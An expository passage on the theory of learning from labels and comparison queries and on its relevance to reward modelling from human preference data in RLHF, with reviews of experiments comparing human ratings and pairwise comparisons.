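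A learner restricted to plausible points keeps part of the advantage. Diakonikolas and colleagues study label queries on Gaussian data when the rarer class makes up a fraction p of the examples. A learner that chooses from a pool of m points needs about d/(p log m) labels, apart from logarithmic factors, so it gains little over passive learning unless the pool is exponentially large. A learner that may ask about any point the distribution could produce needs about 1/p + d labels, again apart from logarithmic factors.

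The difference arises because random points in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. Finding one rare example takes about 1/p queries and barely helps the learner find the next one in the pool. The learner must average about d rare examples to get a clear direction towards their side of the boundary. A learner that can construct points searches around the first rare example instead. If it is given a few rare examples at the start, the 1/p term also disappears.

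Comparisons of real examples do about as well here. Gaussian data are log-concave, so about d log(1/ε) labels and comparisons are enough, with no term in 1/p and no invented patients. The advantage of the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues is that it works even when no halfspace fits all the labels. Its error is at most a constant factor times the best halfspace's error, plus ε.

### When a computer answers

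Unusual queries are fine if the answers come from arithmetic. The k-SUM problem is to decide whether some k of n given numbers add up to zero. Kane and colleagues treat it like SUBSET-SUM, with the numbers as weights, but allow only examples with exactly k ones. A label query then gives the sign of one sum (positive, negative or zero), and a comparison query gives the larger of two sums.

The examples have small whole-number features, so their inference dimension is at most of order n log k, and boosting gives a method that uses order kn log² n questions. If each question could involve only k numbers, as a label query does, the learner would need order n^⌈k/2⌉ questions, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. For three numbers out of 1,000, the two formulas give about 300,000 and a million questions. For three out of a million, they give about 1.2 billion and a trillion. Comparisons, which involve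 up to 2k numbers, are the smallest questions that can keep the count this close to n, because Ailon and Chazelle proved in 2005 that if every question involves fewer than 2k numbers, the count must grow faster than n by some power of n.

Sorting sums works in the same way. Two lists of n numbers produce n² sums of one number from each list, and sorting them by direct comparison takes order n² comparisons. Kane and colleagues allow asking whether one sum exceeds another by more than a third exceeds a fourth, and order n log² n questions are then enough.

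These are counts of questions only, so they don't give a program that solves k-SUM in nearly n steps. Here inference dimension is a tool for proving that short sequences of questions exist.

### Ordinary labels and fewer possible rules

A learner can also use only plain labels of real examples and make stronger assumptions about the rule instead. On the circle, labels fail because the boundary can face in any direction. Black and colleagues observe that some set of n points still requires n labels even if all the possible directions lie within an arbitrarily narrow cone. But if the weight vector comes from a known list of D directions, order D + log n labels are enough for any pool, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

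A simple method uses order D log n labels. For each direction, the learner sorts the pool along it, which needs no queries, and uses binary search to find where the label changes. This leaves D candidate rules. The learner then queries points where two candidates disagree, and each answer eliminates at least one candidate. Black and colleagues improve on this by running the binary searches in parallel, choosing queries so that a fixed number of answers either eliminates a direction or shrinks the undecided part of the pool by a constant factor for all directions at once. Ignoring constants, this reduces the number of labels from about 20,000 to about 1,020 for 1,000 directions and a million points.

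In the most common case, the rule tests a single feature against a threshold, and D is the number of features. The list can also be longer. It has 800 directions if there are 20 features and at most two of them matter, each with a weight of 1 or −1.

The method needs D orderings of the examples, one of which puts all the negatives before all the positives, and it doesn't use the geometry. A hospital might have a dozen severity scores on file, one of which separates the patients who need treatment from those who don't. If the constants are small, the learner could then label a million records by asking a few dozen ordinary questions about real patients. A version for imperfect scores allows the best rule to mislabel a fraction of the patients up to a small constant times ε, but needs about log D times as many questions.

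## Does the theory apply to human preference comparisons?

Developers of language models collect many human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

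Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log P over the recorded pairs, with the chosen answer as y, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

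### The argument and its premises

Each choice is a comparison query about the score r. Since comparisons can reduce the number of answers needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), it is tempting to conclude that human preferences are an unusually efficient way to supervise an AI system. Kane and colleagues encourage the thought by listing neural networks among the possible scores f. But the conclusion follows only if five things are true:

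1. The score behind people's preferences also determines what they approve of.
2. The possible scores have a small inference dimension on the data.
3. The learner chooses its questions and may compare any two examples.
4. The answers are accurate enough.
5. The learner only has to find which examples people would accept, without ranking them or measuring how much better one is than another.

### One score for preference and approval

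People's preferences may not follow a score. If annotators choose answer A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they choose A over C 84 per cent of the time. If they choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the formula fits exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as one model that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. It may fail if the developer makes the better answer by editing the worse one. Even when the formula fails, training finds the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on the pairs compared. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities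 were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula held and 6.6 when it did not.

Inference from error-free answers uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need the full formula. However, if someone's answers contain even one circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no rule fits them all.

A score that fits every preference may still not show which answers people approve of. Adding a constant to all scores changes no comparison, and when people compare only answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt. Suppose every answer to a question about cooking is acceptable and every answer to a request for help with a burglary is not. Comparisons rank the answers to each prompt, but they don't show that the best answer about burglary is worse than the worst one about cooking. In a linear reward model, any feature that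 depends only on the prompt cancels out of these comparisons, so its weight can't be learned from them. A learner that has to accept or reject answers therefore needs labels, possibly for many kinds of prompt.

### Neural networks and linear rewards

The known bounds on inference dimension with comparisons cover halfspaces, under various restrictions, and classes that reduce to them, such as quadratics in one variable. For polynomials of higher degree, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues rely on questions about the derivatives of the score instead of comparisons. Nobody seems to have published a comparable bound for neural networks, and a short construction shows that none can hold for all of them. It needs only one input and three hidden units. Let ReLU(t) be t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The function

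b_i(x) = ReLU(x − i + 1) − 2 ReLU(x − i) + ReLU(x − i − 1)

equals 1 at the whole number i and 0 at every other whole number. The score −1 therefore makes every whole number negative, while the score −1 + 2b_i(x) makes only i positive. The two scores are identical at every other whole number, so no comparison among the others can reveal the label of i.

Limited precision solves the problem for halfspaces, but not for these small networks. On the whole numbers from 1 to N, their inference dimension is greater than N. A trained reward model probably doesn't single out isolated answers like this, but a useful theorem would need an assumption that rules such networks out or makes them improbable.

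The theory is more likely to apply when the reward is linear in fixed features. A developer can freeze a trained language model, use its internal summary of a prompt and answer (the "embedding") as the features, and learn only the weights on those features. Pukdee and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings contain 4,096 numbers.

Locating a boundary with d features takes at least on the order of d log₂(1/ε) yes-or-no answers, whatever the questions are. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 answers. The formula omits a constant, so this minimum is correct only in order of magnitude. The table compares it with the passive formula d/ε.

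| Error ε | d log₂(1/ε) | d/ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9,500 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 410,000 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 54,000 | 41 million | 750 |

Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons, and each model mispredicted between 18 and 26 per cent of test pairs. At such error rates, log(1/ε) and 1/ε are nearly the same, so even an ideal learner would save few queries. The exponential saving matters only for far more accurate reward models.

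The general theorem's bound is far above the lower bound, and at an error of 0.01 it guarantees no saving over passive learning. If each of the 4,096 features takes one of 65,536 evenly spaced values, the bound for limited precision gives an inference dimension k of at most about 280,000. With k at that maximum, the boosting algorithm starts with a sample of 4k points, or about 1.1 million, while a passive learner needs about 410,000 labels in total.

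The results for typical data are more favourable. Hopkins and colleagues showed that on the order of d log(1/ε) labels and comparisons are enough when the features follow a log-concave distribution. Whether the embeddings of real answers are close to log-concave is an empirical question. The result also requires fixed embeddings, but developers often retrain the whole network along with the final weights.

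### When comparisons are the labels

Comparisons help when they are a second kind of question, asked in addition to labels. When the aim is to predict preferences, that advantage disappears because the comparisons are themselves the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) represents a pair of answers by a single vector z, which changes sign if the two answers swap places. The annotator's choice is then a label for z, and the rule to be learned is a homogeneous halfspace. The equivalent of a comparison query would be a question about two pairs, such as "Is A better than B by more than C is better than D?" Ordinary preference data contain no answers to such questions.

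Any exponential saving must then come from choosing which pairs to compare. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that a passive learner can predict preferences from random, error-free comparisons, using a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, the usual rate for passive learning from labels. Passive learners cannot in general avoid the 1/ε factor, even when they have both labels and comparisons.

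There is a strong theoretical case for letting the learner choose its pairs. Labels alone failed on a ball because one class could be very rare, but a random pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so neither class of pairs is rare. If the features of the answers are log-concave, so are the differences between independent answers. Balcan and Long's algorithm then needs only about d log(1/ε) comparisons and no other labels. This exponential saving doesn't depend on the inference dimension, but it requires accurate comparisons and the freedom to compare independent answers. If both answers in a pair must share a prompt, the differences come from a mixture of distributions, one for each prompt, and the mixture need not be log-concave even if each distribution is.

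Ge and colleagues also ask whether a learner can recover the weights themselves. They assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the learner can construct any pair of options. Their algorithm works along one direction in the space of possible weights at a time. It constructs two options whose difference splits the remaining range in half, asks which is better and keeps the half that fits the answer. With error-free answers, this takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) comparisons, or about 52,000 for 4,096 features and an error of 0.01 in the weights.

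For a language model, the learner would have to write two answers whose embeddings differ in exactly the computed direction. These answers might be as meaningless as a blurred image between a 5 and a 7. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this objection but cite work in which researchers successfully generated artificial examples for text classification.

### Active ranking

Choosing which comparisons to make can also help a learner produce a complete ranking. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm ranks n objects with d known features using on the order of d log n comparisons on average, far fewer than a random selection needs. In two dimensions, 100 objects form 4,950 pairs, and their bound implies that a random selection must include at least 71 per cent of them to have an even chance of determining the ranking. In simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more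 than twice the minimum number of comparisons that any method needs.

The gap is so wide because the ranking has to be exactly right. If predicting 99 per cent of pairs correctly is enough, the usual passive formula gives only about 500 random comparisons, up to a constant, for two features and 95 per cent confidence. The d log n result also holds only on average. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the objects can require at least n − 1 comparisons.

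Some of the advantage remains when the learner has no features. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies how to find the best k of n items from noisy comparisons. A passive learner needs about n log n/g² comparisons, where g is the difference between item k and item k + 1 in the chance of beating a random rival. An active learner can stop asking about an item once it is clearly inside or outside the top k, so each item needs only about 1/d² comparisons, where d is that item's distance from the cut-off. Suppose the aim is to find the best ten of 100 answers, whose chances of beating a random rival are spaced half a percentage point apart. Ignoring logarithms, a passive learner needs about 4 million comparisons and an active one about 130,000, though both numbers still grow with 1/g².

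### Which comparisons connect the data

Most preference data come from a fixed list of pairs, so their value depends on which pairs are on the list. If no pair links one group of answers to another, the list can't show how the two groups compare. When answers are compared only within prompts, each prompt has its own separate group, and only the features that the prompts share connect the groups.

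Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to any class of scores. For two candidate scores that differ on the answers of interest, they divide how much the predictions differ on the compared pairs by how much the scores differ on the answers of interest. The "connectivity" of the data is the smallest such ratio for any two candidates, so low connectivity means that some important difference hardly shows up in the comparisons. Their bound on the error in the learned score differences is inversely proportional to the connectivity. They measure differences only among answers to the same prompt, so high connectivity doesn't imply that the scores are comparable across prompts.

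They also tested the measure on real data by training a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. They then evaluated all four rewards on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers. The margin in the table is the average size of the learned score differences.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
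|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gives better results than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. With only four datasets, one of them from the same source as the test, it is hard to separate the effect of connectivity from the effect of general similarity to the test questions.

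### What choosing pairs has gained in practice

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) provide the best experimental evidence for efficient preference learning. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks, all attached to the same reward model, predicted the winner of every pair, and the algorithm requested a choice for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it selected "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

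With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. In ordinary RLHF, the original model produced all the answers, and training began only after all the choices had been collected. Asghari and colleagues project that their method with a million choices would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

Only part of this gain comes from choosing which pairs to compare. The new method also updated both models after every 64 choices and changed the training rule to stop performance from collapsing. A version with these changes but random pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. The choices came from a larger reward model, which Google had trained on human feedback and which was also used to evaluate the results. Each choice was drawn at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the data did have a single underlying score.

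The 1,000-fold projection doesn't imply a logarithmic number of queries either. Asghari and colleagues fit the win rate after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each method. The shortfall from a perfect win rate therefore falls as a power of n. Going from a 10-fold to a 1,000-fold saving requires b to be roughly twice as large for the new method as for the old one. This would be a very valuable improvement, but an exponential saving would make the shortfall shrink by a constant factor with each fixed number of extra choices.

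*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) separates the choice of questions from the learning method. Its experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, including running, handling objects and navigating a maze. In each task the learner had a pool of 150,000 pairs of short movement sequences. It started with answers about 8 pairs and then made 60 queries. The answers came from the task's true reward, but about 5 to 15 per cent of them were wrong. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

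Zhou and Biyik ran five methods of estimating uncertainty, each with chosen and with random pairs, and repeated every run with 12 random seeds. The chosen pairs were those with the highest expected information gain,

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the information in a yes-or-no answer and the averages run over the reward models that the learner still considers plausible. This favours pairs on which the models disagree although each is confident. It avoids pairs that all the models consider a toss-up. The table shows how much choosing pairs improved the learning curve, measured by the normalised area under it.

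| Method | Gain from choosing pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Their own method, PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With chosen pairs, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. Choosing pairs improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01, so even with random pairs it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen pairs. In these tasks, a better way of learning from the answers helped more than a better choice of questions. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods fitted the labels well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences.

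*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no gain from actively selecting pairs for language models. The study trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Other models acted as judges and supplied the preferences. With the same number of labelled pairs, active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some failures. Under two of the judges, Gemma-2B's general test scores fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with actively selected pairs.

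The selection rules may explain part of the disagreement between these results. Oh and colleagues selected uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward, so the estimates already clearly favoured one response. Asghari and colleagues selected pairs whose outcome was uncertain. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result doesn't show that choosing pairs is useless. The 20-fold increase in computing time matters less when the labels come from doctors instead of another model, because the computing may then cost less than the labels.

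### How accurate the answers have to be

The Bradley–Terry formula is a model of noise. When two scores differ by a small amount s, the better answer wins with probability about ½ + s/4. This is Tsybakov noise with κ = 2, for which the number of queries needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Halving the error then takes about four times as many queries. So the standard model of preference data is incompatible with the exponential saving, unless the scores are so far apart that close comparisons are rare.

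Near-ties are nevertheless worth asking about. Zhao and Jun point out that a learner gains little from asking about a pair whose winner is already clear, even if the size of the difference is uncertain. If it estimates one difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5, it should ask about the second, because only that range includes zero. Many earlier methods would ask about the first because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun report that their approach outperformed existing methods on real preference data. But the number of labels it needs still grows with the inverse square of the smallest differences, because they want the learner to get every pair in the pool right.

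Ge and colleagues prove that if all the available pairs are near-ties, the number of random comparisons needed for learning grows exponentially in 1/ε for some distributions, because each comparison is almost equally likely to favor either answer. Their measure counts an error on such a pair in full, even though the error does little harm when the two answers are almost equally good. They also show that a number polynomial in 1/ε is enough under milder conditions on the data.

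Their active algorithm handles noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With Bradley–Terry noise, 4,096 features and an error of 0.01 in the weights, their formula gives tens of billions of repetitions per question. The number is so large partly because scores in their model differ by at most 1, so even the clearest comparison gets a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. Repetition also doesn't help if a person makes the same mistake each time.

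Jamieson and Nowak's noise-tolerant algorithm avoids repeating comparisons. To decide between objects i and j, it compares both with other objects that probably rank between them, and takes a vote. Jamieson and Nowak tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. It requested 14.5 per cent of the pairs when it used a two-dimensional map of the sounds, and 18.5 per cent with a three-dimensional map. The resulting rankings contradicted about 30 per cent of all the human answers, but rankings taken directly from the maps contradicted 21 to 23 per cent. Most of the error therefore came from human inconsistency or from the maps, and asking about only a sixth of the pairs added about 8 percentage points.

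The reliable learners would fail on data like these. The noise-tolerant version by Hopkins and colleagues keeps the number of queries logarithmic only under Massart noise, and with very high overhead.

### A boundary, a ranking or an amount

The theory fits best when a developer wants a filter, such as one that blocks dangerous answers. Annotators could label some answers as acceptable or unacceptable and say which of two others is more dangerous, even if those two respond to different prompts. The labels and comparisons would then both help to locate the same boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

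RLHF uses scores differently. A developer who samples 16 answers and keeps the best needs 15 accurate comparisons to find it if the learner has no features to infer from. Ranking all 16 takes at least 45 in the worst case, because there are about 21 trillion possible orders. Features reduce these numbers only if there are many more answers than features. With 4,096 features, a linear score can put 4,000 answers in any order if their embeddings are affinely independent. Ranking them therefore takes about 42,000 comparisons, while accepting or rejecting them takes at most 4,000 labels.

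Reinforcement learning also depends on how much better one answer is than another. In the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the training signal for an answer depends on the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gets the sizes of the differences wrong therefore produces the wrong signal.

Error-free comparisons may give no information about those differences. Ge and colleagues give an example in which one option in every pair is better on every feature. With non-negative weights, that option always wins, so the answers are the same whatever the weights are. But if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, we can estimate the weights from how often they choose each option. Suppose one option is one point better on a single feature and equal on the rest. If it wins 62 per cent of the time, the weight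 of that feature is about 0.5, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) is 0.62. With enough variety in the pairs, the error in the estimated weights shrinks like √(d/n) after n comparisons.

Reward learning therefore uses people's inconsistency to estimate how far apart two answers are, but the same inconsistency makes inferred labels unsafe. If everyone always chose the better answer, the learner could infer labels safely, but the Bradley–Terry fit would keep improving as the differences between scores grew, so the data would not determine the size of those differences.

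## Comparisons against ratings: what has been measured

Query complexity counts a label and a comparison as one query each, but a person may take longer to give one than the other, and may get one wrong more often. The total time people spend answering is the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers. The number of answers needed depends on how often they are wrong and how much information a correct one provides.

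Most experiments test comparisons against ratings, which are scores on a scale such as 1 to 5. A label is a rating with only two levels, so results about ratings apply only partly to labels. Researchers call ratings "cardinal" feedback and comparisons "ordinal" feedback.

### Time per answer

A judge has to take in two items to compare them but only one to rate it. If a judge needs r seconds to take in an item, c seconds to decide a comparison and s seconds to decide a rating, then a comparison takes 2r + c seconds and a rating takes r + s. The comparison is quicker only if s − c > r, meaning that the time saved in deciding is greater than the time needed to take in the second item.

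Reading often takes up most of the time needed to make a judgment. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers judged how relevant web pages were to a search. They decided fastest when they had to pick one of two pages, but each page took more than 20 seconds to read, so rating single pages was significantly faster overall. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate a caption, and comparisons were not significantly faster.

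Lawyers showed the opposite pattern. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers evaluated legal documents that a language model had written for 30 tasks. For each task, a lawyer received three documents and either scored each one against a rubric (a detailed list of criteria) or compared them in pairs. The median time was 4.73 minutes per score and 1.92 minutes per comparison. Working through a rubric is slow, so s was large. The design also kept reading time per comparison low, because three documents form only three pairs and the lawyer had two new documents to read for the first comparison, one for the second and none for the third.

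A learner can use this by returning to items the judge already knows. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, make the same point about long videos and books, where most of the effort goes into watching or reading. Placing an item among familiar reference items should therefore take the judge less effort per comparison than judging fresh pairs.

The best-known measurements for small items come from Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They ran seven tasks on the crowd platform Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers, and randomly assigned each worker to compare items or to score them. The table gives figures from a later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). The error rate for scores is how often the scores of two consecutive items put them in the wrong order. Taglines and search results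 have no correct order, so the table gives how often workers disagreed on those tasks. Times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
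| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared items finished in 44 to 73 per cent of the time taken by workers who scored them. But they saw the same items in pairs, so if each item appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many answers. A single comparison would then have taken 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a single score. For the ten photographs in the age task, that would be 6.2 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per estimate. If so, counting a comparison and a score equally is a fair approximation when the items are small.

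### Errors per answer

In the same table, direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the taglines, where workers disagreed slightly more when they compared. An old argument for ratings is that asking for scores can never lose information, because scores can be turned into comparisons. That would be true if people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, but these results suggest that they do something else.

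One reason is that people use scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, each with 50 paintings and five experts. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same qualities. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

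Comparisons avoid this problem, and the experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. All five gave the same answer on 42.4 per cent of the pairs, against 28.7 per cent when the researchers derived the answers from the ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the items identically and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, since the experts had studied every painting before they compared them.

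Ratings, however, did better per hour of expert time. A typical expert took 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair and 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting, but there were many more pairs than paintings, so the comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from the full panel's ratings, and those ratings took about a fifth of the time that one expert's comparisons did. These correlations measure how stable each method's rankings are, not how accurate they are.

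Fewer pairs might have been enough, but comparing would still have taken longer than rating. Sorting 50 objects by any method takes about 214 comparisons. At 21 seconds each, these would take 75 minutes, while an expert rated all 50 paintings in about 28. Most published studies favour comparisons, and Fageot and colleagues know of only one exception, by Wang and Shah in 2019. The timings for the paintings are also evidence for ratings when expert hours are scarce.

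In the legal study, comparisons were faster and more accurate than ratings, but it is unclear what the lawyers were detecting. Yang and colleagues had instructed the language model to write documents at three quality levels. The lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 66.9 per cent of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked it higher in 54.2 per cent of pairs. The higher-level documents were also longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and estimated that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers' success rate falls from 66.9 per cent to about 56, little better than the rubrics. This correction may be too large, because a good legal analysis often has to be longer, and length may also have raised the rubric scores.

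Language models show a similar pattern when they act as judges. Yang and colleagues tested eight of them on the legal documents, and all eight identified the better document more often by comparing than by scoring. Zhao and colleagues used the vision model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge paintings and then trained it on its own judgements. After training on scores derived from its comparisons, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.709 with the expert ranking, against 0.557 after training on its direct scores. The comparisons required about 31,000 calls to the model, compared with 3,000 for the direct scores.

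### What a correct answer reveals

A correct label or comparison gives at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 5 can give 2.3 bits, and one from 0 to 100 can give 6.7. Noise makes the last digits of a fine-grained score worthless, so whether comparisons are worth more than scores depends on how noisy the scores are.

Shah and colleagues model each answer as having a Gaussian error, with standard deviation σ_c for a score and σ_o for a comparison. If n scores are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is dσ_c²/n. If n comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of items, it is dσ_o²/n times a constant that doesn't depend on n or d. Choosing comparisons can therefore reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor, but not exponentially. Their bounds on the constant are very loose. If qualities range from −1 to 1 and σ_o is 1, the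 theorem doesn't guarantee that comparisons give a smaller error unless scores are 100 times as noisy. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a small sample with known answers.

For items of nearly equal quality, standard statistics gives the constant as π/4, or about 0.79, when d is large. If a comparison were just the difference between two noisy scores, σ_o² would be 2σ_c², and comparisons would require π/2, or 1.57, times as many answers as scoring. The two methods require the same number of answers when σ_o is about 1.13σ_c, which is 20 per cent less noise than subtracting two scores would produce.

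The Mechanical Turk data allow a rough check. If all pairs in a task were equally difficult, the error rates in the table would imply that comparing produced less noise than subtracting scores: 39 per cent less for circles, 34 per cent for piano notes, 20 per cent for spelling and 12 per cent for distances. By this calculation, comparisons should be better for piano notes, scores should be better for distances, and spelling should be a tie. When the researchers estimated the true values from the answers of five workers, the squared error for spelling was almost the same (0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores), and comparisons were better for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). But comparisons were also better for distances (0.168 against 0.330). People may misjudge long distances in similar ways, which would distort scores more than comparisons.

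Coarse ratings from different people have a further problem. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that everyone agrees on the order of n items and never makes a mistake, but that each person says "yes" only to items above their own cut-off, which the learner doesn't know. Ratings can then separate two items only if someone's cut-off lies between them. A nearly perfect ranking takes on the order of n² people, compared with n log n comparisons. For 100 items, that is about 10,000 people against roughly 660 comparisons.

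The number of people is so large because some items almost tie. If 100 scores fall at random between 0 and 1, neighbours are about 0.01 apart on average, but the closest two are only about 0.0001 apart. It takes about 10,000 random cut-offs before one lands between them. A slightly imperfect ranking needs far fewer people. When scores and cut-offs have the same distribution, m people leave a total uncertainty of about 2n²/m places across n items, so with 1,000 people and 100 items the average uncertainty is a fifth of a place per item.

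Ratings can also contain information that comparisons lack, even when every answer is correct. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, study a learner that wants to find the parameter θ of a probability distribution. It sees random samples, each with a label that says "good" if the sample's log-density plus a known constant η is positive. For the exponential distribution, the density of a sample x is θe^(−θx), so x is good if

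log θ − θx + η > 0.

Suppose θ is 2 and η is 1. Samples below 0.85 are good and the rest are bad. With more labels, the learner can locate this cut-off more precisely and use it to work out θ. Another value, θ = 0.62, has the same cut-off, but the learner can tell the two apart by the average of the samples, which is 0.5 when θ = 2 and 1.6 when θ = 0.62. Comparisons reveal nothing about θ. The difference between the log-densities of x and y is −θ(x − y), so the smaller sample has the higher density for every θ, and the learner knows every answer in advance.

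Comparisons can also be informative when labels are not. If the score of x is 10 − |x − θ|, and both x and θ lie between 0 and 1, every label is positive, so the labels give no information about θ. But comparing 0.2 with 0.6 shows whether θ is below or above 0.4. Jourdan and Flammarion prove that neither kind of feedback is always more informative. In the cases where labels help, the error in θ shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, but only if the labels contain no noise and the learner knows the right family of distributions.

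### Learning from differences between scores

A developer who has already collected scores can still train on comparisons by taking the differences between scores. This changes the training objective, or "loss", without asking people anything new. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when it provably helps. They suppose that the average score of answer a to prompt x is

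r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x),

where the learner can represent f but perhaps not b. The term b(x) might reflect how generous raters are towards a topic, and it has no effect on which answer to a prompt is best.

Suppose f is the number of correct facts in an answer. Raters add 5 points for an easy prompt, so answers with 1 and 2 correct facts score 6 and 7. They add nothing for a hard prompt, so answers with 3 and 4 correct facts score 3 and 4. The best straight line through these four scores has a slope of −1, so a learner that fits the scores directly would prefer answers with fewer correct facts. Within each prompt, one more correct fact raises the score by one point. A learner that fits the score differences within each prompt finds the correct slope of +1, because b(x) cancels.

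Taking differences can also discard most of the evidence. Suppose b(x) is zero, one prompt has answers with feature values 0 and 0.1, and another has answers with feature values 10 and 10.1. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, fitting all four scores estimates the slope to within about 0.1σ. Fitting the two differences estimates it only to within 10σ, because the feature values in each pair differ by only 0.1 and each difference includes the noise of two scores.

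Lee and colleagues prove that both effects occur in general. When the learner chooses from a finite list of functions, the error bound for direct fitting includes a term for the part of b(x) that those functions cannot represent. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and it is absent from the bound for fitting differences. For linear functions, which method is better depends on the size of b(x) and on how much the answers to the same prompt vary. The proofs assume bounded scores with independent noise, and fitting differences requires at least two scored answers per prompt.

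### Mixing ratings and comparisons

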